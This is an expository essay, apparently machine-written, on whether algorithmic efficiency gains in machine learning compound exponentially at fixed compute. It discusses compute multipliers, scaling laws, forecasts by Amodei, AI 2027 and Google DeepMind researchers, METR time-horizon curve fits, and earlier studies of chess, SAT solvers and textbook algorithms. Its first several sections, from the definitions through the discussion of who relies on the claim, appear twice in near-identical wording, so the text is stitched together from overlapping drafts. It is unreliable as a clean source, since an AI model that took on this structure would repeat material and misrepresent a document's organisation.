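# Whether algorithmic progress in machine learning is exponential at constant compute

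## The claim and the terms it uses

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI models, as distinct from growth in the hardware they train them on. Researchers usually measure it as a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given result. For example, if a 2024 method matches the result of a 2022 method with a quarter of the computation, methods became four times as efficient in two years. Many forecasts of AI assume that such efficiency gains compound at a steady yearly rate, regardless of how much computing power anyone has. That assumption combines several claims, and people often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for the others.

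### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A large language model is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training feeds it text in small pieces, words or parts of words, which go by the name of tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that its predictions improve. For such models a rule of thumb gives the bill:

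C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

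Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, here 4.) A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

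A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to data. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss, A/C^α, by about 11%. Bengio and colleagues report that such patterns have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but call them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

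### The compute multiplier and effective compute

If a new method reaches the small model's loss with 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰, the old method needs twice as much compute to match it, so the new method has a compute multiplier of 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the actual compute times the multiplier. If the developer also doubles the original compute budget to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, effective compute is 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed to produce the new model. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, likewise calculates that using twice the compute with methods that need half as much increases effective compute fourfold (METR, 2025).

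Epoch AI warns that it is too simple to treat a better method as shifting the whole curve to the left on a graph of performance against compute, because the old and new curves may not be parallel. If they aren't, the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP differs from the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP, and effective compute has a single value only at a stated scale. Some important improvements do seem to depend on scale in this way.

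The phrase "the same result" is also hard to define because, as METR points out, no individual benchmark faithfully compares models of drastically different ability. Earlier studies mostly used perplexity, which misses improvements in post-training, the later training that shapes a model for tasks and that produced the "reasoning" models. METR instead proposes a theoretical panel of experts who would judge performance from benchmarks and other investigations. This is reasonable for a forecasting exercise but hard to use in a regression, so published growth rates still depend on the performance measure each study chose.

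The word "algorithmic" is misleading too, since most estimates count better training data along with better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* groups algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. RAND's *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* lists generating synthetic data and pruning existing data as one of two channels for improving algorithms. Bengio and colleagues treat data as a third input, separate from compute and algorithms, but the growth rates they quote come from a literature that mostly does not. As Epoch AI describes the usual method, researchers use an estimate of each model's training compute, some measure of its capabilities, and its release date. Most estimates combine data and algorithms because researchers can't tell from this information whether a model got its score from a better architecture or from cleaner text.

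### Three claims

"Algorithmic progress is exponential" can mean any of the following.

1. The compute needed for a fixed result falls by a constant factor each year. If the factor is g, a result that costs C₀ today will cost C₀/gᵗ after t years. At g = 3, a common estimate for language models, the requirement halves about every seven and a half months.
2. The results from a fixed training budget grow exponentially. Here the compute stays put and the performance moves.
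3. The gains would continue at their present rate in a compute freeze, that is, if the compute available to the whole field stopped growing.

Most of the measurements concern the first claim. Getting from there to the second requires knowing how performance responds to compute, and it may well respond slowly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives some illustrative figures in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he uses them for another purpose. He supposes that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. If better methods cut the cost of any given score fourfold each year, a year's progress is worth about 0.6 of a tenfold increase, or 12 points. A developer who spends $10 million every year gets 40%, then 52%, then 64%.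 In this example, the cost of a fixed result falls exponentially, while the result from a fixed budget rises linearly.

Some other measure of performance, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, might grow exponentially with the same savings, so the first claim leaves the second open. People who write about the subject do not always distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues first say that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2–6x per year, "reducing the compute needed for equivalent performance". A page or so later, citing the same study, they write of "an additional 2–6x performance gain per year". The first wording describes a saving. The second, read literally, means that performance itself multiplies by two to six every year. The study's finding does not depend on this, and an exam score capped at 100% could not keep growing that way.

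The third claim is harder to establish from the data, which come from years when compute grew severalfold annually. Even good evidence for the second claim would not settle it. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which it released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, and the newer model does substantially better on MMLU. But the comparison holds constant only the compute used in a single training run. Over those five years, researchers also gained more machines for experiments and larger models to draw on for training data. If the discoveries depended on that growth, freezing the supply of compute would slow them down, and comparing two models with equal training compute could not reveal this.

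### Who relies on the claim, and in what words

Amodei's figure is probably the most quoted. "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year," he writes of the shift in the cost curve. This is a modest version of the first claim, since it is a guess and covers only the present. He thinks the rate has risen since 2020, when a paper by his team estimated it at about 1.68x a year. By these estimates, the rate more than doubled in five years, so it was not constant. He uses the figure to discuss DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had just alarmed investors. He argues that at 4x a year, a model that cost several times less than American models of the previous year was roughly what one should have expected.

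Amodei's 4x also covers more than the 1.68x did. He notes that the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and he counts new generations of chips among the things that shift the curve. Anyone who multiplies his 4x by a separate figure for better hardware may therefore count the chips twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, makes this objection with an example. A company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, buys more chips, finds that the larger cluster only manages 40%, and then engineers its way back to 60%. The last step could be called a 1.5x compute multiplier, but it only restores the company's earlier efficiency, and the added chips are already counted as growth in compute. The essay also argues that 4x a year, compounded over seven years, gives an absurd total of about 16,000x. This objection seems weaker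 to me than the first, since Amodei never says that the rate was 4x throughout.

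## The claim and the terms it uses

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI models, as distinct from growth in the hardware they train them on. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If a 2024 method needs a quarter of the computation that a 2022 method needed, methods became four times as efficient in two years. Many forecasts of AI assume that these efficiency gains compound at a steady yearly rate, regardless of how much computing power is available. That assumption combines several claims, and people often take evidence for one of them as evidence for the others.

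### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A large language model is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers feed it text in small pieces (tokens, which are words or parts of words), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions improve. For such models a rule of thumb gives the bill:

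C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By comparison, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

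Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

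A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are fitted constants. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining reducible loss by about 11%. Bengio and colleagues report that such patterns have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, and call them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

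### The compute multiplier and effective compute

If a new method reaches the small model's loss with 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰, it has a compute multiplier of 2, because the old method needs twice as much compute to match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls this multiplier the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the actual compute times the multiplier. If the developer also doubles the original budget to 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, effective compute is 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is what the old method would have needed to match the new model. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, likewise calculates that using twice the compute with methods that need half as much increases effective compute fourfold.

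Epoch AI warns that it is too simple to picture a better method as shifting the whole curve of performance against compute to the left, because this assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. If they are not, the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP differs from the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a multiplier means little without the scale at which it was measured. Some important improvements do seem to depend on scale.

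The phrase "the same result" is also hard to pin down, because, as METR points out, no individual benchmark faithfully compares models of drastically different ability. Earlier studies often used perplexity, which misses improvements in post-training, the later training that shapes a model for tasks and that produced the "reasoning" models. METR instead proposes a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge from benchmarks and other investigations. That is reasonable for forecasting but hard to use in a regression, and published growth rates still depend on the performance measure each study chose.

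The word "algorithmic" is also misleading, because most estimates count better training data along with better algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts algorithms, data quality and training techniques under one heading. RAND's *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence* lists generating synthetic data and pruning existing data as one of two channels for improving algorithms. Bengio and colleagues, however, treat data as a third input, separate from compute and algorithms. Most estimates combine data and algorithms because the usual method can't separate them. As Epoch AI describes that method, a researcher has an estimate of each model's training compute, some measure of its capabilities, and its release date. The researcher can't tell from these whether a model scored well because of a better architecture or cleaner text.

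### Three claims

"Algorithmic progress is exponential" can mean any of the following.

1. The compute needed for a fixed result falls by a constant factor each year. If the factor is g, a result that costs C₀ today will cost C₀/gᵗ after t years. At g = 3, a common estimate for language models, the requirement halves about every seven and a half months.
2. The results from a fixed training budget grow exponentially. Here the compute stays put and the performance moves.
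3. The gains would continue in a compute freeze, that is, if the compute available to the whole field stopped growing.

Most of the measurements concern the compute needed for a fixed result. Converting them into growth on a fixed budget requires knowing how performance responds to compute, and it may well respond slowly. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives an illustration in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he uses the figures for another purpose. He supposes that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. If better methods cut the cost of any given score fourfold each year, a year's progress is worth about 0.6 of a tenfold step, or 12 points. A developer who spends $10 million every year then gets 40%, 52% and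 64% in successive years. In this example, the result from a fixed budget rises linearly even though the cost of a fixed result falls exponentially.

Another measure of performance, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, might grow exponentially with the same reductions in compute. Those reductions therefore don't establish whether performance at constant compute grows exponentially, and people who write about the subject sometimes miss this. Bengio and colleagues first say that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2–6x per year, "reducing the compute needed for equivalent performance". Later in the same chapter, citing the same study, they describe "an additional 2–6x performance gain per year". Read literally, the second phrase means that performance itself multiplies by two to six every year, which an exam score capped at 100% could not keep doing.

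The data are even weaker evidence about a compute freeze, because they come from years in which compute grew severalfold annually. Even good evidence of growth at fixed training compute would not settle whether that growth would continue in a freeze. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which the company released in 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, and the newer one does substantially better on MMLU. But that comparison holds constant only the compute for a single training run. Meanwhile, the field's supply of compute for experiments kept growing, and so did the models that developers could use to generate training data. If the discoveries depended on that growth, they would slow down in a freeze, and a comparison of two models trained with equal compute could not reveal this.

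### Who relies on the claim, and in what words

Amodei writes of the shift in the cost curve, "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year." The number describes how fast the cost of a fixed result falls. It is a guess about the current rate, which he thinks has risen since a 2020 paper by his team put it at about 1.68x a year. He uses it in an argument about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheaply trained model had just alarmed investors. At 4x a year, he reasons, a model somewhat weaker than year-old American ones, at about an eighth of their cost, would have been on trend. In his account, companies don't hold compute constant, because they immediately spend the savings on training smarter models.

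Amodei's 4x also seems to cover more than the 1.68x did. He notes that the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account", and he counts new generations of chips among the things that shift the curve. Anyone who multiplies his 4x by a separate figure for better hardware may therefore count the chips twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay of February 2026, makes a similar objection. In its example, a company runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% on the larger cluster, and then improves its engineering to get back to 60%. The last step could be called a 1.5x compute multiplier, but it only restores the original utilisation, and the figure for compute growth already includes the extra chips. The essay also compounds 4x over seven years to get about 16,000x, and rejects that result as absurd. This argument is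 less persuasive, since Amodei never says the rate was 4x throughout.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Takeoff Forecast*, one of its supplements, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put the median time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence at about one year, "assuming no increases in training compute". They first estimate how long human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware, rather than extending the historical trend, and they expect those researchers to "run into diminishing returns". Their median estimates for the three successive steps are roughly 4, 19 and 95 years. The steps differ in size, so the lengthening intervals don't cleanly measure a slowing rate, but they hardly suggest that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a constant one. The forecast falls to one year because they expect AI systems to speed up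 the research, fivefold at the start and two-thousandfold by the end.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, gives a looser version in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He attributes about half of AI scaling since 2020 to algorithmic progress. "If we hold compute constant, but get 10x algorithmic progress," he writes, "then we get 5x overall AI improvement." The 10x here means ten times the usual pace of discovery, not a compute multiplier of ten. The half that came from compute drops to zero and the other half runs ten times as fast, so the total is 0.5 × 10 = 5. This works only if algorithmic progress can continue without growth in compute. Alexander himself raises the objection that researchers need compute for the experiments that show which algorithms work. He answers that cleverer or faster researchers would still get more out of the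 same machines, and that most of the AI researchers his group surveyed expected some speed-up.

In the AI Futures Project's later, more elaborate *AI Futures Model* (2025), progress depends on inputs such as labour and compute for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find. Some simulated runs reach superintelligence within months of full research automation. In others, the acceleration fades and resumes only with more compute.

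The simplest calculation of growth in effective compute is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind. It multiplies 1.5x a year for better hardware, 2.5x for larger investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then rounds down to 10x. Over a decade, 10x a year compounds to a factor of ten billion, and the 3x for algorithms alone compounds to a factor of about 59,000. The total therefore depends heavily on the paper's premise that "the net effect of algorithmic efficiency improvements is as if hardware fleets were grown." A compute multiplier describes one result, at one scale, against one older method, so it doesn't show that a better method is equivalent to extra hardware, which can run any program at any scale.

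Genewein and colleagues are careful about what the effective compute would achieve, writing that it may lead to "linear or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between". They are less careful about a freeze. They estimate that if investment in compute stopped growing at its present pace, the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year because of better hardware and algorithms. This calculation assumes that the algorithmic rate stays at about 3x whatever happens to investment.

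Statistical studies can make a similar choice. In an Epoch AI newsletter, the writer guesses that progress is about 10x a year (with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x) and recalls that one of their own papers modelled progress as exponential and dependent only on time. Such a fit assumes that progress is exponential and estimates its rate.

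## When a constant rate of efficiency gain makes performance grow exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. As a formula, y = y₀ × gᵗ, where y₀ is the starting value, t is the time in years and g is the annual factor. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + t × log g, so exponential growth is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential growth can be slow, as with savings that earn 1% a year. A quantity that goes from 100 to 400, 900 and 1,600 in successive years grows much faster, but not exponentially, because its annual factor falls from 4 to 2.25 and then to about 1.8.

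Many studies report a halving time instead of an annual factor. If the compute needed for a given result halves every m months, methods become 2^(12/m) times as efficient each year. A halving time of 16 months corresponds to a gain of about 1.7x a year, nine months to about 2.5x, and four months to 8x.

### One efficiency gain in different units

Suppose a developer trains a model with the same amount of compute every year, while methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then triples every year, so it grows exponentially. Whether performance also grows exponentially depends on how one measures it.

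In small training runs, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the reducible loss, the part above a floor they put at 1.9, was proportional to C^−0.093, where C is training compute. If effective compute triples each year, the reducible loss is multiplied by 3^−0.093, or about 0.90, so it falls by about 10% a year. This proportional rate is constant, but the total loss declines slowly towards the floor. A model with a loss of 2.9 today would have a successor at 2.80 next year and another at 2.26 in ten years, by which time methods would be about 59,000 times as efficient.

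Performance grows linearly rather than exponentially when measured with the capability index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which rises by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Since ln 3 is about 1.10, efficiency that triples every year adds about 0.185 to the score each year. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at this pace it would take between five and six years to cover that distance with compute fixed.

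The same steady gain in the index becomes exponential growth when measured by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × index − 4.58). Each increase of 0.185 in the index therefore about doubles the horizon, since e^(3.69 × 0.185) ≈ 2.

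Unlike the other measures, benchmark accuracy follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as capability increases. Ho and colleagues model the score as σ(α(C − D)), where C now stands for the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The table shows all of these measures over six years. The starting index and time horizon are roughly those of GPT-4, and the benchmark is an imaginary one with α = 5 and a starting score of 5%.

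| Year | Effective compute | Reducible loss | Capability index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 8 minutes | 12% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.82 | 1.97 | 16 minutes | 25% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.74 | 2.15 | 31 minutes | 46% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.66 | 2.34 | 1 hour | 68% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.60 | 2.52 | 2 hours | 84% |
| 6 | 729 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 4 hours | 93% |

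The benchmark score cannot keep growing exponentially, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The score more than doubles in each of the first two years, so those measurements alone might well look exponential. But a score of 46% can double only once more, and by 68% another doubling is impossible.

These conversions are rough. The 0.168 figure is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, whose individual values range from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 a year. The calculation also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, an assumption Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

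### Whether one unit is the right one

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody knows which column of the table shows how fast AI is really improving. It describes the straight line of the capability index and the steep curve of the time horizon as "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". If capability were proportional to time horizon, the essay points out, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Few people would accept that, but the index is no more natural a unit, because the distances between its scores depend on the S-shaped function its designers assumed.

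Proportional growth is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero, and the index has none. Ho and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 a score of 2.28 and its successor o3 a score of 2.51, both in high-effort settings, an increase of 10%. On the rescaled version of the index that Epoch AI now publishes, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, an increase of 3%. Neither percentage is meaningful, for the same reason that it makes no sense to call today 10% hotter than yesterday in degrees Celsius. One can compare the sizes of two steps on such a scale, but one can't meaningfully ask whether the index grows exponentially.

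Minutes have a true zero, so a time horizon can double, but equal multiples of it may be very unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The first three years of the worked example fall almost entirely in the 2-to-30-minute range. If better methods raised a model's underlying ability at a steady pace, its horizon would grow very quickly in those years and then slow down, instead of doubling at regular intervals.

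### How to test for an exponential shape

Once someone has chosen a unit, whether the growth is exponential is an empirical question. Two measurements cannot settle it, because an exponential curve fits any two positive values y₁ and y₂, taken at times t₁ and t₂, with an annual factor of (y₂/y₁)^(1/(t₂ − t₁)). More dates help, but the measurements also need to cover a wide range of values. A quantity that rises linearly from 100 to 110 and then 120 has annual factors of 1.10 and 1.09, and with ordinary measurement error nobody could tell this from exponential growth. The exponential also has to fit better than other plausible shapes, such as a straight line on the ordinary scale, a curve that levels off or a series of steps.

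METR's time horizon shows how much such a test can establish, although it does not measure algorithmic progress. The models in the series used more and more compute, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that this growth drove the trend. Kwa and colleagues had an unusually long series of 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, with horizons from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, a range of more than 3,000-fold. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons explained at least 96% of the variation, with a doubling time of 207 days, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. The researchers declined to fit more complicated curves to so few models, and warned that the early part of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and eventually levels off, looks very similar to an exponential.

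Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such an S-curve to 15 METR models and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms, and they scored both on the horizons. On that scale the few longest horizons account for nearly all of the error, and being wrong by a factor of two about a 2-second horizon adds almost nothing. Their data also stop in November 2025. METR's series, which Nguyen and Fithian follow to May 2026, kept rising exponentially, which is strong evidence against the simple S-curve.

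Ge and colleagues argue that an exponential might arise if overall capability is the product of several components, such as pretraining and training for reasoning, that each follow their own S-curve. They prove that if the curves start one after another, the product grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then drops each time a component levels off, and growth stops after the last one. In this model, a constant growth rate requires new components to keep arriving as old ones level off. A straight line on a logarithmic graph would show that new components had arrived on time so far, but not that they will continue to.

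Even with good data, several shapes may fit about equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, compared an exponential, two curves that can accelerate beyond it and one that levels off. They fitted METR's recent results almost equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The exponential reached a one-month horizon around September 2028, the quadratic version around November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never. The reanalysis gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, but notes that a doubling time only makes sense for the exponential because it keeps changing in the other cases. A METR researcher replied that the rival shapes would do worse on the full series back to 2019. The reanalysis then added the older models and found that the fits were still nearly equal, though the trend now had a visible kink.

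A stricter test is to score each curve's predictions on results that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curve shapes on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early models, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of the measures, including the capability index and the logarithm of the time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was roughly two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best.

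Two straight lines on the logarithmic scale mean that the time horizon grew exponentially at two different rates, while two straight lines for the index mean that it rose by a constant amount each year, with a different amount in each period. A single average would not show the change in either case. Epoch AI finds that the best index score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before, so a single rate for those four years would be too high for the first half and too low for the second.

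### Jumps and smooth growth

Of the alternatives to steady exponential growth, progress in sudden steps is the hardest to rule out. Suppose methods in one field become three times as efficient every year, while in another nothing improves for almost three years and then a single discovery makes methods 27 times as efficient. Over three years, both fields average a 3x gain per year, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

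| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 |
| Jumps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 729 |

In the second field, the annual rate depends on which dates a researcher compares. There is no progress from year 0 to year 2, but the rate is 1.9x a year from year 0 to year 5 and 5.2x from year 2 to year 6. A straight line fitted to the logarithms for all seven dates gives 2.9x a year and explains 84% of the variation, which many people would take as good support for smooth exponential growth. With more jumps the fit would be even better, because total growth would keep increasing while the steps stayed about as close to the line. To see the steps, a researcher has to measure often enough to get points between the jumps, then check how far each point is from the line.

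The difference matters for planning, because a developer in the second field who counts on a threefold gain next year gets no gain in two years out of three. Real progress may be closer to this uneven pattern than the usual figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much individual innovations contributed and concluded that progress looks "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

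A headline rate usually can't show whether progress was exponential, because the method used to estimate it often assumed a constant rate. For example, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted image-recognition results with a formula in which the logarithm of effective compute rises by the same amount every year. The paper estimated that compute requirements halve every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a gain of 2.5x per year, with a range of about 1.4x to 8x. The interval reflects uncertainty about the size of the yearly gain, assuming the gain is the same every year. The same formula would also have produced a single rate if all the progress had come in two or three jumps.

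## Measurements on separate tasks, from chess and equation solving to image recognition

Before anyone fitted trends to large language models, researchers measured algorithmic progress on individual tasks that programmers had worked on for years, such as playing chess or naming the objects in a photograph. They tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from faster machines. Five such studies appeared between 2013 and 2022. All found some fast progress, but the rates range from almost nothing to several doublings a year.

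### Six domains with long records

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) is an early survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Grace collected records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and machine learning. In its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI equated algorithmic progress with better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware. Few of the records came from fixed hardware, so Grace often had to estimate the improvement from faster machines alone and subtract it from the total.

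Some of Grace's cleanest data came from Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which a solver must find values for true-or-false variables that meet a set of conditions, or show that none exist. A regular competition times many solvers on the same problems, and it used the same hardware in 2007 and 2009. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The times fell by 19% a year on average, but by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. She thinks the newer computers used in 2011 probably cannot explain so large a difference. Individual problems varied even more, with some taking almost as long as before and others a tiny fraction of the time.

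Mixed-integer programming covers planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Grace had results for successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, all tested on the same 1,852 problems and apparently on the same hardware. Speed roughly doubled every year, although some versions brought more than five times as much improvement as others.

For chess, Grace had to separate software from hardware herself. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The best programs gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Grace used older experiments in which a program played versions of itself that searched further ahead. A machine six times as fast could search one level deeper, which added about 200 points for programs up to the standard of 1980 and less for stronger ones. Her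 estimates are noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress.

In 2008 the Swedish chess rating list moved to much faster computers just as a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. The top rating jumped, but the list alone makes it hard to separate the effects of hardware and software. Two other lists that had not changed their hardware also show a jump at about that time, so at least part of the gain came from software.

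If software supplied half of the 50 points, a chess program on unchanging hardware would have gained roughly 25 points a year. Its rating would have grown linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent would have grown exponentially, by about 15% a year.

The remaining domains gave weaker evidence. Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and hardware again accounted for about half of the gain. The largest number ever factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but computing power grew about ten-thousandfold over the same period, and Grace could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware. In physics simulations about half of the gain came from software, but her source was a report that argued for large-scale simulation and had probably picked examples that showed progress. In machine learning, percentage accuracy was mostly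 levelling off. The main exception was an image-recognition contest that Geoffrey Hinton's team won in October 2012 with an error rate of 15%, while everyone else was at about 25%. This result was so recent that Grace could only quote an email about it. AI Impacts, a research project that republished the survey's findings, notes that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning had made more progress by 2017.

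Grace concluded that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly came in small increments that formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She judged this from the plots and did not test an exponential against other shapes. Chess was a partial exception, because nearly all progress after 2006 came in one jump.

### Textbook algorithms

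In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid generalising from a few well-known cases by identifying 113 families of algorithms from 57 computer science textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. For each method, they recorded how the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the input, n. If an old method takes n² operations and a new one takes n log n, the improvement is the ratio of the two, about 50,000 when n is a million. The annual rate of improvement over t years is the t-th root of that ratio, minus one.

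About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because someone found a practical method for a problem that had been impractical to solve at any useful size. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware rose from 18% for a thousand items to 43% for a billion.

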